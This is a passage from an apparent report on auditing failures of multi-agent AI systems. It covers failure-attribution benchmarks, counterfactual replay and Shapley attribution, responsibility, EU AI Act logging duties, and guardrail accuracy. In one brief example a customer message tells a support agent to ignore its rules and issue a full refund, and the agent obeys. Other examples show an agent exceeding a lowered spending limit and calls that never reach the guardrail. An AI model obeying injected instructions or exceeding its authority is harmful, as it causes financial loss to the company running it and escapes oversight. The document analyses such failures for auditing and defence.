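Experts disagreed much more in a study by In and colleagues. For the study's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts separately read 289 runs and judged whether each step had helped cause the failure. They also wrote down their reasons and what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. The disagreement rate between some pairs of experts reached about 60%. In one illustration, two analysts disagree because one expects the agents to search the web first and the other accepts writing code first.

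The two benchmarks conflict less than they appear to. TraceElephant's experts had a shared definition and chose one step per run. MP-Bench let its experts flag any number of steps and deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct run should look like. Its percentages also exclude every step that all three experts considered harmless, which removes many cases of agreement. Experts probably agree moderately well when they share a definition and have the full record, and much less when each has to decide what the agents should have done. Neither study tested this directly by giving the same runs to experts with and without a definition.

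Experts agree much more on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked people to sort failures in software tasks into categories, such as whether the agent or the task itself was at fault. Their agreement was 0.929 on kappa, a measure similar to alpha. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. If a broad category is enough to decide what to do next, an auditor doesn't need to rely on an exact step.

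In and colleagues argue that models scored low on earlier benchmarks largely because the benchmarks allowed only one answer. They asked each model about the same run three times, ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them, and compared this ranking with the one from the three experts. A perfect ranking would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short runs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking.

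A single label does make some reasonable answers count as wrong. But a score of 0.44 on long runs is still low, and Chen and colleagues showed that missing inputs also explain part of the poor performance on Who&When. MP-Bench found that different models make usefully different suggestions. Combining one answer each from GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50 on the long runs, higher than three answers from any one of them.

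### Results from October and November 2026

Scores on Who&When have roughly tripled since 2025. The methods behind the best recent results work quite differently.

Liao and colleagues use a model to trace the final error back through the run to where it started, and to look for loops in which the agents keep trying without making progress. The model then judges which correction would have saved the run, without rerunning anything. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to recognise decisive steps from the internal activations of a larger model as it processes the run. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and uses handoffs and repeated figures to select the steps that contributed to it, so the model has less text to read. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026)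 simply asked recent models for the answer.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.76% | 29.31% |
| Zheng and colleagues, asking GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.38% | 35.71% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 50.00% | 32.76% |
| Zheng and colleagues, asking Opus 4.8 | 46.03% | 39.29% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.43% | 33.33% |

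The order of the rows means little, partly because the conditions differed and the samples are small. Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each task, while Liao and colleagues didn't. Every percentage that Zheng and colleagues report for long runs is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that they tested only 28 of them. If so, Opus 4.8's 39.29% is 11 correct answers, one more than GPT-5.6 Terra gave. Over all 184 runs, Luo and colleagues' method was correct on 86 (46.74%), only four more than the next best method with the same model.

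Results also change when other researchers run the same method. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which previously had the top result, reported 29.31% for the long runs. Jin and colleagues got 24.14% from its method, and Luo and colleagues got 13.79% with one model and 10.34% with another.

Identifying the agent that caused a failure is still easier than identifying the step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.14% of Zheng and colleagues' long runs but the right step in 35.71%.

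Failures in much longer runs are still very difficult to locate. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Without access to the correct answers, their best step accuracy was 23.60%. It rose to 36.23% when answers within five steps of the label counted as correct, and the average answer was 35 steps from the label. A developer who started reading at the suggested step would often be in the wrong part of the run.

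The highest score comes from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark with planted faults. Researchers created its 12,326 failed runs by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a fault, so they knew the cause of each failure without asking experts. Jin and colleagues' method found the step with the planted fault in 91.42% of the test runs after training on other runs from the same benchmark.

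That result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary failures. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, scored 63.58% on *Who&When Pro* but only 31.99% and 18.97% on the short and long runs of Who&When. Planted faults therefore seem easier to find even without that training, perhaps because they stand out in an otherwise successful run.

A model may have picked up the relevant information even when it answers poorly. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models, using runs with known labels. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 47.62% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.29%. Some of the gain may come from the classifier learning which kinds of step the expert labelers tend to choose.

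A shortlist of candidate steps is probably the most useful output for an audit. On one part of TraceElephant, the first choice of Jin and colleagues' method matched the labelled step in 35.69% of runs, while its top five included that step in 78.04%. The auditor still has to test the candidates, and Luo and colleagues note that they haven't yet checked whether correcting the steps their own method identifies would repair the runs.

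### Rerunning from a chosen step

An auditor can test a candidate step by counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the system from that step with something changed. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes as little as possible by resampling the agent's action, which means drawing a new one from those the agent might have taken. The software restores everything the agent had at that step, including its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages. It then runs the same model again to get a new decision and lets the run continue to the end. Because a model's choices vary, one rerun shows very little, so the software repeats the process many times and counts the bad outcomes.

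Suppose the refund company does this in a test copy of its system. There is no false note in this version of the case, and the orchestrator simply made a copying error that it makes about one time in ten. The company redraws each step 100 times, with these invented results:

| Step redrawn | Overpayments in 100 reruns | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1, request for the order | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
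| 2, reply of $480 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 3, handoff with $4,800 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 4, payment prepared | 100 | 96.3% to 100% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 100 each | 96.3% to 100% |

The original run ended in an overpayment, so resampling any of the first three steps cuts the chance of an overpayment from 100% to about 10%. By effect size alone, the harmless request at step 1 looks as important as the faulty handoff.

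This happens because redrawing a step also reruns every step after it. When the company redraws step 1, the orchestrator later writes a new handoff, and it gets the amount right in 90 of the 100 reruns. Redrawing step 2 also makes the orchestrator write a new handoff. When the company redraws step 4, the software keeps the original handoff, so the payments agent receives $4,800 every time.

Shah therefore defines the cause as the latest step that still changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. This is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the table it is step 3, because a fresh decision there usually prevents the overpayment and one at any later step never does.

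The rule and the usual definition, which takes the earliest decisive error, both lead to step 3 here, although they search in opposite directions. The usual definition applies only to steps that contain an error, so the search can start from the beginning of the run without stopping at step 1. Redrawing does not identify errors, and it gives every earlier step credit for the fresh decisions that follow it, so the search has to start from the end.

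The point of commitment and the earliest decisive error can be different steps if someone might still have caught the mistake. The software can't redraw a human reviewer's decision, so the company's reruns must have reused the recorded approval, which guaranteed that redrawing step 6 would change nothing. Suppose the company instead shows the payment to 100 new reviewers and 40 reject it. Step 6 is now the latest step that changes the outcome, so the point of commitment moves from the handoff to the approval, while the earliest decisive error is still step 3.

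Shah demonstrates the method on a similar case. A customer's message to a support agent contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent has already decided to pay by then. The reruns correctly identify that decision as the cause.

Redrawing can't find the cause when an agent makes the same mistake every time. If the orchestrator were wrongly instructed to add a zero to every amount, new draws of step 3 would all produce $4,800. Every row of the table would then show 100 overpayments, and the method would find no cause. Shah's software offers four other changes that could help: forcing a particular action, replacing what a tool returned, editing the earlier messages, or switching to a different model. Forcing the orchestrator to write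 $480 would show that the handoff mattered, and correcting its instructions would show why the handoff was wrong.

*AgenTracer* uses replay to label failed runs for training. According to Shah, it substitutes a correct action, which tests whether a better action would have prevented the failure. Redrawing the agent's action from the same position tests whether the agent would usually have chosen a better one. A developer needs both results to decide whether to correct an instruction or add a check for occasional slips.

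### When a failure needs two errors

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Suppose the payments agent was instructed to compare every handoff with the order database but skipped this check at step 4. The overpayment then required both the wrong amount at step 3 and the skipped check. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each agent would get its step right on a second attempt.

If the auditor corrects only step 3, the customer receives $480 despite the skipped check. If the auditor corrects only step 4, the payments agent catches the wrong amount. Either correction prevents the failure, so each step looks fully responsible, and their shares of responsibility add up to 200%. If the auditor instead starts from a run with both errors corrected, putting back either one alone does no harm, so neither step seems to matter.

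The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, avoids both problems. The auditor starts with both steps redrawn, restores the original actions one at a time, and credits each step with the change that restoring it makes. The auditor then repeats this in the other order and averages the two credits for each step.

Let v(S) be the probability of an overpayment when the steps in S keep their original actions and the actions at all other steps are resampled. In this case, v(∅) = 0, v({3}) = 0, v({4}) = 0 and v({3, 4}) = 1.

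| Order of restoring the errors | Credit to step 3 | Credit to step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, then step 4 | v({3}) − v(∅) = 0 | v({3, 4}) − v({3}) = 1 |
| Step 4, then step 3 | v({3, 4}) − v({4}) = 1 | v({4}) − v(∅) = 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each step gets half of the total effect of 1. Equal shares of the causal effect don't mean that the two agents' developers are equally to blame.

Real agents sometimes repeat a mistake, which lowers the total. Shah tested the method on an artificial case of this kind, where the total effect of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong again in 30% of new draws. The chance of a bad outcome is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with both steps redrawn and 0.3 with one redrawn. The exact share of each step is

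½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence. The estimates added up to 0.909, very close to the exact total.

The calculation requires many more reruns as runs get longer. Seven steps can be kept or redrawn in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so running each combination 100 times would take 12,800 reruns. The software reduces this number by randomly sampling the possible orders, but a smaller sample makes the estimates less certain. For most audits, it would make sense to redraw single steps first and calculate shares only for a few steps that seem to interact.

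### Limits of replay

Models that run on a supplier's computers don't replay exactly. Even with the randomness setting at zero, small rounding differences can change the output, and these depend partly on how many other requests the computers are processing. Some recent models don't let customers change the setting. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replayed step produces the original action. A model on the company's own computer can replay exactly if its random numbers have a fixed starting point. If the supplier has withdrawn the original model since the failure, reruns can only show how a different model would have behaved.

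Tools are a bigger practical obstacle. Rerunning the live refund system 100 times could send 100 payments, so the company needs to replace the payment tool with one that records requests without moving money. It also needs the order database as it was on the day of the failure, because the records agent might otherwise retrieve an order that has since been corrected. Shah used only simulated tools and didn't try to replay real ones with side effects.

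The outcome also needs a reliable test. Checking whether the payment exceeded $480 is easy, but deciding whether a research report was misleading may require another model, whose mistakes would add to the uncertainty. Shah recommends using fixed rules for this test where possible.

The evidence that the method finds the right cause comes from artificial cases with only a few steps, where Shah had set the causes in advance. These cases show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold. Shah also treats a run as a single sequence of decisions, but the agents in a multi-agent system may work in parallel and read each other's notes. The planted faults in *Who&When Pro* would be a harder test of the method, since their causes are known and the runs come from 26 existing benchmarks.

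## Deciding who is responsible

Suppose reruns show that the orchestrator's handoff caused the $4,800 payment. The refund company still doesn't know who should answer for it, because an orchestrator can't repay money or take the blame. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, distinguishes causal attribution, which identifies the agent that produced an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation on whose authority that agent acted. An investigation can identify the agent but not the principal, for example when several teams' agents share one login. Identifying both still doesn't establish that anyone did something wrong.

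### Cause, duty, authority and liability

A person can help cause an outcome without being at fault. The employee who entered the customer's request helped cause the overpayment, since there would have been no payment without the request, but that employee had no duty to check the amount.

The duty to prevent an overpayment comes from a policy, a contract, a job description or a law. Someone who had this duty and did nothing can be responsible for the overpayment. If the finance manager was supposed to test the orchestrator every month and never did, the manager may be partly responsible but won't appear in the trace.

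Someone given a duty also needs the authority and information to carry it out. A reviewer who can approve payments but not reject them can't stop a wrong one, and a reviewer who can't see the order can't tell whether the amount is right.

Legal liability depends on the laws and contracts that apply, and it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. In many countries, someone who receives money by mistake has to return it, so the customer might owe the company $4,320. Employers are also commonly liable for mistakes their employees make at work.

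| Question about a person or company | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did they help cause the overpayment? | Inputs and outputs of each step; results of reruns; history of changes to the agents |
| Did they have a duty to prevent it? | Refund policy in force that day; assigned review duties; named owner of each agent's version and settings; contracts |
| Did they have the authority and information to prevent it? | Delegation chain; permissions in force at the time; what the reviewer's screen displayed; options to reject or stop the payment |
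| Are they legally liable? | All of the above, plus the size of the loss and the applicable law |

### Delegation and permission records

A delegation chain shows who started a task and what authority each agent passed to the next. Nian and colleagues point out that research on delegation mostly addresses who is permitted to act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved. The refund trace, by contrast, shows that the orchestrator's software started the payments agent, but not whether anyone had authorised the orchestrator to request a payment of that size.

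This gap matters because agents tend to treat a request from another agent as already approved. An agent that lacks permission for an action can therefore ask an agent that has it, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at each delegation and checking it again before every sensitive action. If the software records these checks, an auditor can see where an agent exceeded its authority and who granted that authority.

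A company may be unable to trace an agent's actions to a person if agents share an account, if one agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or if the company never named an owner for the agent. Existing identity systems can prevent all three problems, but only if the company sets them up before the run.

Permissions can change during a run, so the auditor needs their history. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, someone realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. An auditor who saw only the original limit would conclude that the agent had acted within its authority, and one who saw only the current limit might think the company had never authorised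 such a sum. The full history and the time of the agent's last check would suggest that the people who built the system are responsible, because they didn't make it check again.

The person who owns the orchestrator today may not have approved the version that produced the handoff. The model, instructions and tools may also have different owners, so the record should include who approved each one and when.

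### The developer, the company and the approver

Suppose a software firm built the orchestrator and sold it to the refund company. The refund company connected it to a payments agent, wrote the refund policy and designed the approval screen.

The developer's product wrote the wrong amount, so the developer helped cause the overpayment. Its duty depends on what it promised and what it knew. If its own tests had shown a copying error in one handoff out of ten and it didn't tell its customers, it would bear a lot of responsibility. It would bear much less if it had told customers in its instructions to take amounts directly from the order database. The auditor needs the test results, the instructions to customers and the version history. The version history matters most if the refund company had edited the orchestrator's instructions, because that edit might have introduced the error.

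The company chose a guardrail that doesn't check amounts and relied on one person to catch any mistake. It also let agents pass the amount in free text. Reid and colleagues recommend handoffs with fixed fields, which software can check. A simple comparison with the order record would have stopped this payment. In this example, the case against the company is the strongest of the three because it had the authority to add that comparison before the run, and the guardrail's settings show that it didn't. To find out which manager made that decision, the auditor would need design documents and change approvals, which are rarely part of a trace.

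The approver had a clear duty, because the policy required a person to check the amount. If the screen showed the $480 order total beside the $4,800 payment and offered a way to reject it, the approver had everything needed for the check and failed to do it. If the screen showed only $4,800, the approver couldn't have done the check from that screen. Whether the approver should then have opened the order or refused to approve without it depends on training and instructions. Without a saved copy of the screen, the auditor can't tell which case applies, and the company shouldn't assume the one that suits it.

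More than one of the three can be fully responsible. The company had only one check on the amount and the approver ignored two different figures on the screen, and neither failure excuses the other.

Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance, to roles such as system owner or approver, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive step afterwards. This is especially useful when several individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no decisive step exists. Assigning accountability this way determines who has to investigate, respond and put things right, but not who was at fault. A company could also misuse it by naming an owner who has no power to change the system.

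### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility when several people contribute to an outcome, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). The degree of responsibility of an action is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this action decides the outcome. If the action already decides the outcome by itself, k is 0 and the degree is 1. If no set of other changes could make the action decisive, the degree is 0.

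Suppose the company replaces its reviewer with three checking agents, and a payment goes out if at least two approve. All three approve the $4,800 payment. Changing one agent's vote wouldn't have stopped it, because two approvals would have remained. But if one of the other two agents had rejected the payment, the first agent's vote would have been decisive. One other change is needed, so k is 1 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

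More generally, if n agents approve and m approvals are enough, each approving agent has degree 1/(1 + n − m).

| Agents approving (of 3) | Approvals needed | Degree of each approving agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent that voted against the payment has degree 0. The degrees aren't shares of a total. In the second row they add up to 1.5, whereas Shapley values would give each agent 1/3.

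The measure leaves out duty, authority and information. In the original refund run, the handoff, the payments agent's step and the reviewer's approval all have degree 1, because correcting any one of them would have prevented the overpayment. The guardrail's verdict also has degree 1, although nobody had assigned the guardrail to check amounts.

The calculation can also make a badly designed system look better. If ten agents all approve a payment that needs two approvals, each has a degree of only 1/9, even if none of them checked anything. The calculation also assumes that each vote could change separately. Reid and colleagues note that agents that share a model often share its blind spots. Three agents with the same model and instructions may therefore all make the same mistake. If a different model would have caught the error, the person who chose one model for all three settled the vote,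 and that choice has degree 1.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person believed with a second measure, the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Suppose the human reviewer sees only the $4,800 and thinks there is a 1% chance that such a payment is too high. The reviewer's degree of responsibility for approving it would be 1 if the amount is too high and 0 if it isn't, so the degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. If the reviewer also reads the $480 order total, they would put that chance close to 100%, and the degree of blame would be close to 1.

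A reviewer who never looks at the screen would get a low score under this definition, which seems wrong. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what the person should have known. The formula can't determine what that is, so the auditor still has to work it out from the refund policy and the reviewer's assigned duties.

### When several companies are involved

Responsibility is harder to trace when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. A company's system can stop being the first kind without the company noticing. If a customer uses an AI agent to request a refund, for example, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't control.

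Each company can log its own agents, but whoever operates the orchestrator has to make sure that the separate logs fit together. In the refund case, that is the refund company, even though another firm developed the orchestrator. The operator is well placed to do this because its software sends the identifiers and receives the replies. But the operator can't make other firms keep records unless their contracts require it, and it may itself be at fault. An auditor should therefore get the other firms' records directly from them where possible.

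For companies that share a set of rules, Reid and colleagues recommend an identity system that links every agent to a principal whom any participant can verify, and a shared log in which participants can detect changes. Each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signed entry can still be false, but the signature commits the company to its accuracy, which helps in assigning responsibility. If an outside payments firm records that a reviewer approved the refund and signs the entry, but nobody approved it, the firm can't easily deny having made the false statement.

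Shared rules can also make mistakes easier to reverse. In the server example, the seller may already have started on the order, so the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before committing, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. The confirmations would also give an auditor a record of what each side agreed to. In an open environment, a company may not know whom the other agent represents, in which case even perfect logs of its own could fail to lead to a responsible person.

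### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules on logging and human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses people for credit. An ordinary shop refund isn't on the list, so the refund company probably wouldn't have these duties. They would matter if a similar group of agents decided who receives a public benefit.

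The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the rule on automatic logging, and the European Commission's *Article 14* covers design for human oversight. The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, and the provider's duty to keep logs is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

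| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Build the system so that it can record events throughout its lifetime | Monitor the system's operation, which the logs must support |
| Keeping logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it, and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

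Other laws, such as those on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Both companies may need to keep logs for longer if the system's purpose requires it.

None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

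One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had come out by then. Developers therefore still have no official standard for what counts as a sufficient log.

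The Act gives only general guidance on what logs must contain. They must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The Act lists required contents only for certain biometric identification systems, and that list includes the identity of the people who verified a result. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a record of what a reviewer's screen displayed, and neither does OWASP's requirement for audit logs.

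The duty to keep logs under these articles covers only logs under a company's control, which may leave another gap. If an outside firm runs one of the agents and holds its logs, the provider and the deployer may both have no duty to keep them. Whether the logs must be kept would then depend on their contracts.

### Compliance with a logging duty and conduct

A company that kept complete logs for six months has shown that it met its duty to keep them, but those logs may also show that it overpaid hundreds of customers. A company that deleted its logs too early may have broken the law even if its agents made every decision correctly. Without those records, an auditor can't tell whether the decisions were correct, but may reasonably ask why the company deleted the logs.

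Evidence of oversight has similar limits. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends instead documenting the reviewer's name and authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, how to escalate problems, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These records can show that someone had the duty and power to act, but they do not by themselves show that the reviewer checked a particular payment or that reviewers generally catch errors.

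The duties in these articles also fall on companies, not on the individual approver. A regulator could find that a deployer had given its reviewers too little training without deciding whether one of them was careless. Such a finding wouldn't by itself determine who bears the loss from a wrong payment, because that depends on contracts and other areas of law.

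## Measuring what a guardrail's verdict is worth

The company's guardrail returned "allow" before the $4,800 refund went out. How strongly such a verdict supports the claim that a payment was safe depends on what the guardrail checked and how often it makes mistakes.

### What a guardrail sees and returns

Aegis, whose signed records came up earlier, is a guardrail that works by fixed rules. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how it compares the text in a tool call's arguments with 22 patterns in seven categories of risk, such as tampering with a database query or leaking personal data, and then checks the call against the company's own policies. Only high-risk calls get the "pending" verdict, which stops the agent completely. The software then checks for a person's decision every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes.

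Aegis can check only the calls that go through the software it is attached to. If an agent reaches a tool by another route, there is no verdict, and an auditor could easily mistake that for a clean one. Nian and colleagues point out that Aegis records allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states. An auditor also needs to distinguish between several situations in which a call may go ahead without an objection.

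| Log entry | What happened | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The guardrail checked the call and found no problem | The call passed the rules in force at the time |
| Not run | The call never reached the guardrail | Nothing about the call |
| Timed out | No verdict or human decision arrived in time | Nothing about the call; the log should also show whether it went ahead |
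| Outside its rules | The guardrail ran, but no rule covered the property in question | Nothing about that property |

Suppose a company reports that its guardrail let 1,000 payments through in March. If the guardrail checked 940 of them, never received 40 and timed out on 20, then 60 payments went through without a verdict. A log that records only whether each payment went ahead would not distinguish those 60 from the rest.

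In the refund case, a useful entry would list the result for each property: payee passed, policy wording passed, amount not checked. An entry that said only "allow" could lead a reader to assume that the guardrail had checked the $4,800.

Guardrails also tend to miss required actions that an agent didn't take. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) reports that guardrail models and the tests for them mostly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. Yet *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test with 580 scenarios, found that 52% to 57% of the stronger models' failures came from leaving out a required tool call. A guardrail that inspects each call has nothing to inspect when the payments agent skips a required look-up in the order database.

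### Sensitivity, false positives and precision

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of unsafe calls that a guardrail catches. The false positive rate is the share of safe calls that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are unsafe.

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are unsafe. Its guardrail flags 90% of the unsafe calls and 1.2% of the safe ones.

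| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe calls | 1,199 | 98,701 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,289 | 98,711 | 100,000 |

The precision is 90/1,289, or about 7%, so about 93 of every 100 alerts are false alarms. Most alerts are false because the 1.2% false positive rate applies to 99,900 safe calls, while the 90% sensitivity applies to only 100 unsafe ones. The guardrail flags 1.3% of calls, but only 0.1% are unsafe, so the flagged share is a poor estimate of the unsafe share unless someone corrects it for false positives and false negatives.

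In general, if p is the share of calls that are unsafe (the base rate), s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The same guardrail can therefore have almost any precision, depending on where a company uses it.

| Share of calls that are unsafe | Precision, with s = 90% and f = 1.2% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 89.3% |
| 1% | 43.1% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% |
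| 0.01% | 0.7% |

In many guardrail tests, about half the cases are unsafe, as in the top row. Real systems are probably much closer to the bottom rows, so precision measured in a test is a very poor guide to what share of a company's alerts will be real.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading when unsafe calls are rare. The guardrail in the example is 98.8% accurate, but a program that allowed every call would be 99.9% accurate while missing every unsafe one.

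An "allow" from this guardrail is still informative. Before the check, 1 call in 1,000 is unsafe. Among allowed calls, 10 in 98,711 are unsafe, or about 1 in 9,900, so an allowed call is roughly a tenth as likely to be unsafe as an unchecked one.

That reduction applies only to the kinds of problem the guardrail checks for. The refund company's guardrail doesn't check amounts, so it should flag payments with wrong amounts no more often than payments with right ones. Its sensitivity to this kind of error therefore equals its false positive rate, and "allow" verdicts, however many there are, don't change the chance that an amount is wrong.

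### The Aegis test

Yuan, Su and Zhao tested Aegis on 48 attacks based on known techniques and earlier benchmarks, and it blocked all of them. They also ran 500 harmless calls, including database queries and file reads. Aegis wrongly flagged six, which is the 1.2% in the example above.

Six errors in 500 calls are compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 0.4% to 2.6%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common form of attack. A company would get more false alarms than the test suggests if its agents write many such queries, and might get hardly any if they never do. Yuan and colleagues suggest adjusting the rule for particular tools instead of switching it off everywhere.

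Blocking 48 out of 48 doesn't establish a sensitivity of 100%. If the true sensitivity is s and each attack is an independent trial, the chance of catching all 48 is s⁴⁸. For a sensitivity of 90%, this chance is only 0.6%, so the result would be very surprising. The usual 95% lower bound is the sensitivity at which the chance falls to 5%:

s⁴⁸ = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.94.

The test is therefore compatible with a guardrail that misses about 6% of such attacks. A company would need 299 attacks without a miss to establish a lower bound of 99%, and 2,995 to establish one of 99.9%.

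The bound is much weaker for individual categories. Only two of the 48 attacks involved sending data out of the system, and catching two out of two gives a lower bound of 22%. The published breakdown of the 48 has no category for leaks of personal data, although Aegis has a pattern for them.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the 48 attacks as a random sample of those Aegis will face later. They came from published techniques, which a developer would also have in mind when writing the patterns. Several were variants of the same technique, so they were hardly independent. Real attackers can also change their methods once they know what a guardrail catches. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss variants they haven't seen. The 94% is best read as a lower bound for attacks like those in the test, and nobody can calculate a similar bound for future attacks from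 these 48.

Rules can also fit a particular test too closely. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a guardrail with 170 rules that was 95.0% accurate on its developers' own 300 scenarios. With four optional rules that the developers call "benchmark-compatibility rules", it was 97.0% accurate. That two-point gain probably reflects a closer fit to the benchmark more than an improvement that would carry over to other scenarios.

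The refund failure was a copying error, not an attack. A copying error can produce a well-formed payment request, and a test made up of attacks doesn't measure how often a guardrail would catch such errors.

### Judging a step and judging a run

Some guardrails judge each proposed action before it happens. This can prevent harm, but the verdict can't take into account what the agent does next. Others check a completed run for anything unsafe. They have more evidence, but their verdict comes too late to stop an action such as a payment.

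Guardrails built for chatbots usually do neither. *AgentDoG* (January 2026), which introduced a guardrail model for whole runs, explains that earlier guardrail models mostly judge the last message in a conversation. An agent can do something harmful halfway through a run and then finish with a harmless reply, so a guardrail that reads only that reply would miss the harmful action.

A guardrail's error rate per step also differs from its error rate per run. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1.2% of safe steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe run of n steps is 1 − 0.988ⁿ.

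| Steps in a safe run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 11.4% |
| 50 | 45.3% |
| 100 | 70.1% |

With 50 steps, the guardrail would interrupt nearly half of all safe runs at least once. To keep that share to 5%, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per step.

Real errors are rarely independent. Aegis's six false alarms all involved one kind of query, so a run with many such queries might set off several alarms while most other runs set off none. For runs of 50 steps with a false alarm rate of 1.2% per step, the share of runs with a false alarm could be anywhere from 1.2%, if all the alarms fall in the same runs, to 60%, if no run has more than one. The company therefore has to count the affected runs directly. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), for example, reports both the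 share of harmless calls that its guardrail flags and the share of harmless tasks with at least one flag.

Sensitivity also needs careful measurement, because a guardrail may raise an alarm at step 40 when the money left at step 12. *Least-Privilege Auditing* therefore counts a successful attack as stopped only if its guardrail would have flagged the first malicious call.

### How well guardrails do on agent runs

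*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is one of the main tests of run-level judgement. It has 1,000 runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. A language model generated the runs, which average nine turns and together use 1,954 different tools. Many of the safe runs share a scenario with an unsafe one, but in the safe version the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. In some unsafe runs, the risk appears early but causes harm only several turns later.

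The false positive rates below follow from the sensitivity, the precision and the numbers of safe and unsafe runs.

| Model | Designed for | Sensitivity | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Guard | Chat safety | 0.4% | 40.0% | 0.6% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Chat safety | 3.8% | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | Chat safety | 30.9% | 63.8% | 17% |
| ShieldAgent | Agents | 81.4% | 58.0% | 58% |
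| AgentDoG | Agents | 88.9% | 59.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | General use | 87.1% | 68.5% | 40% |
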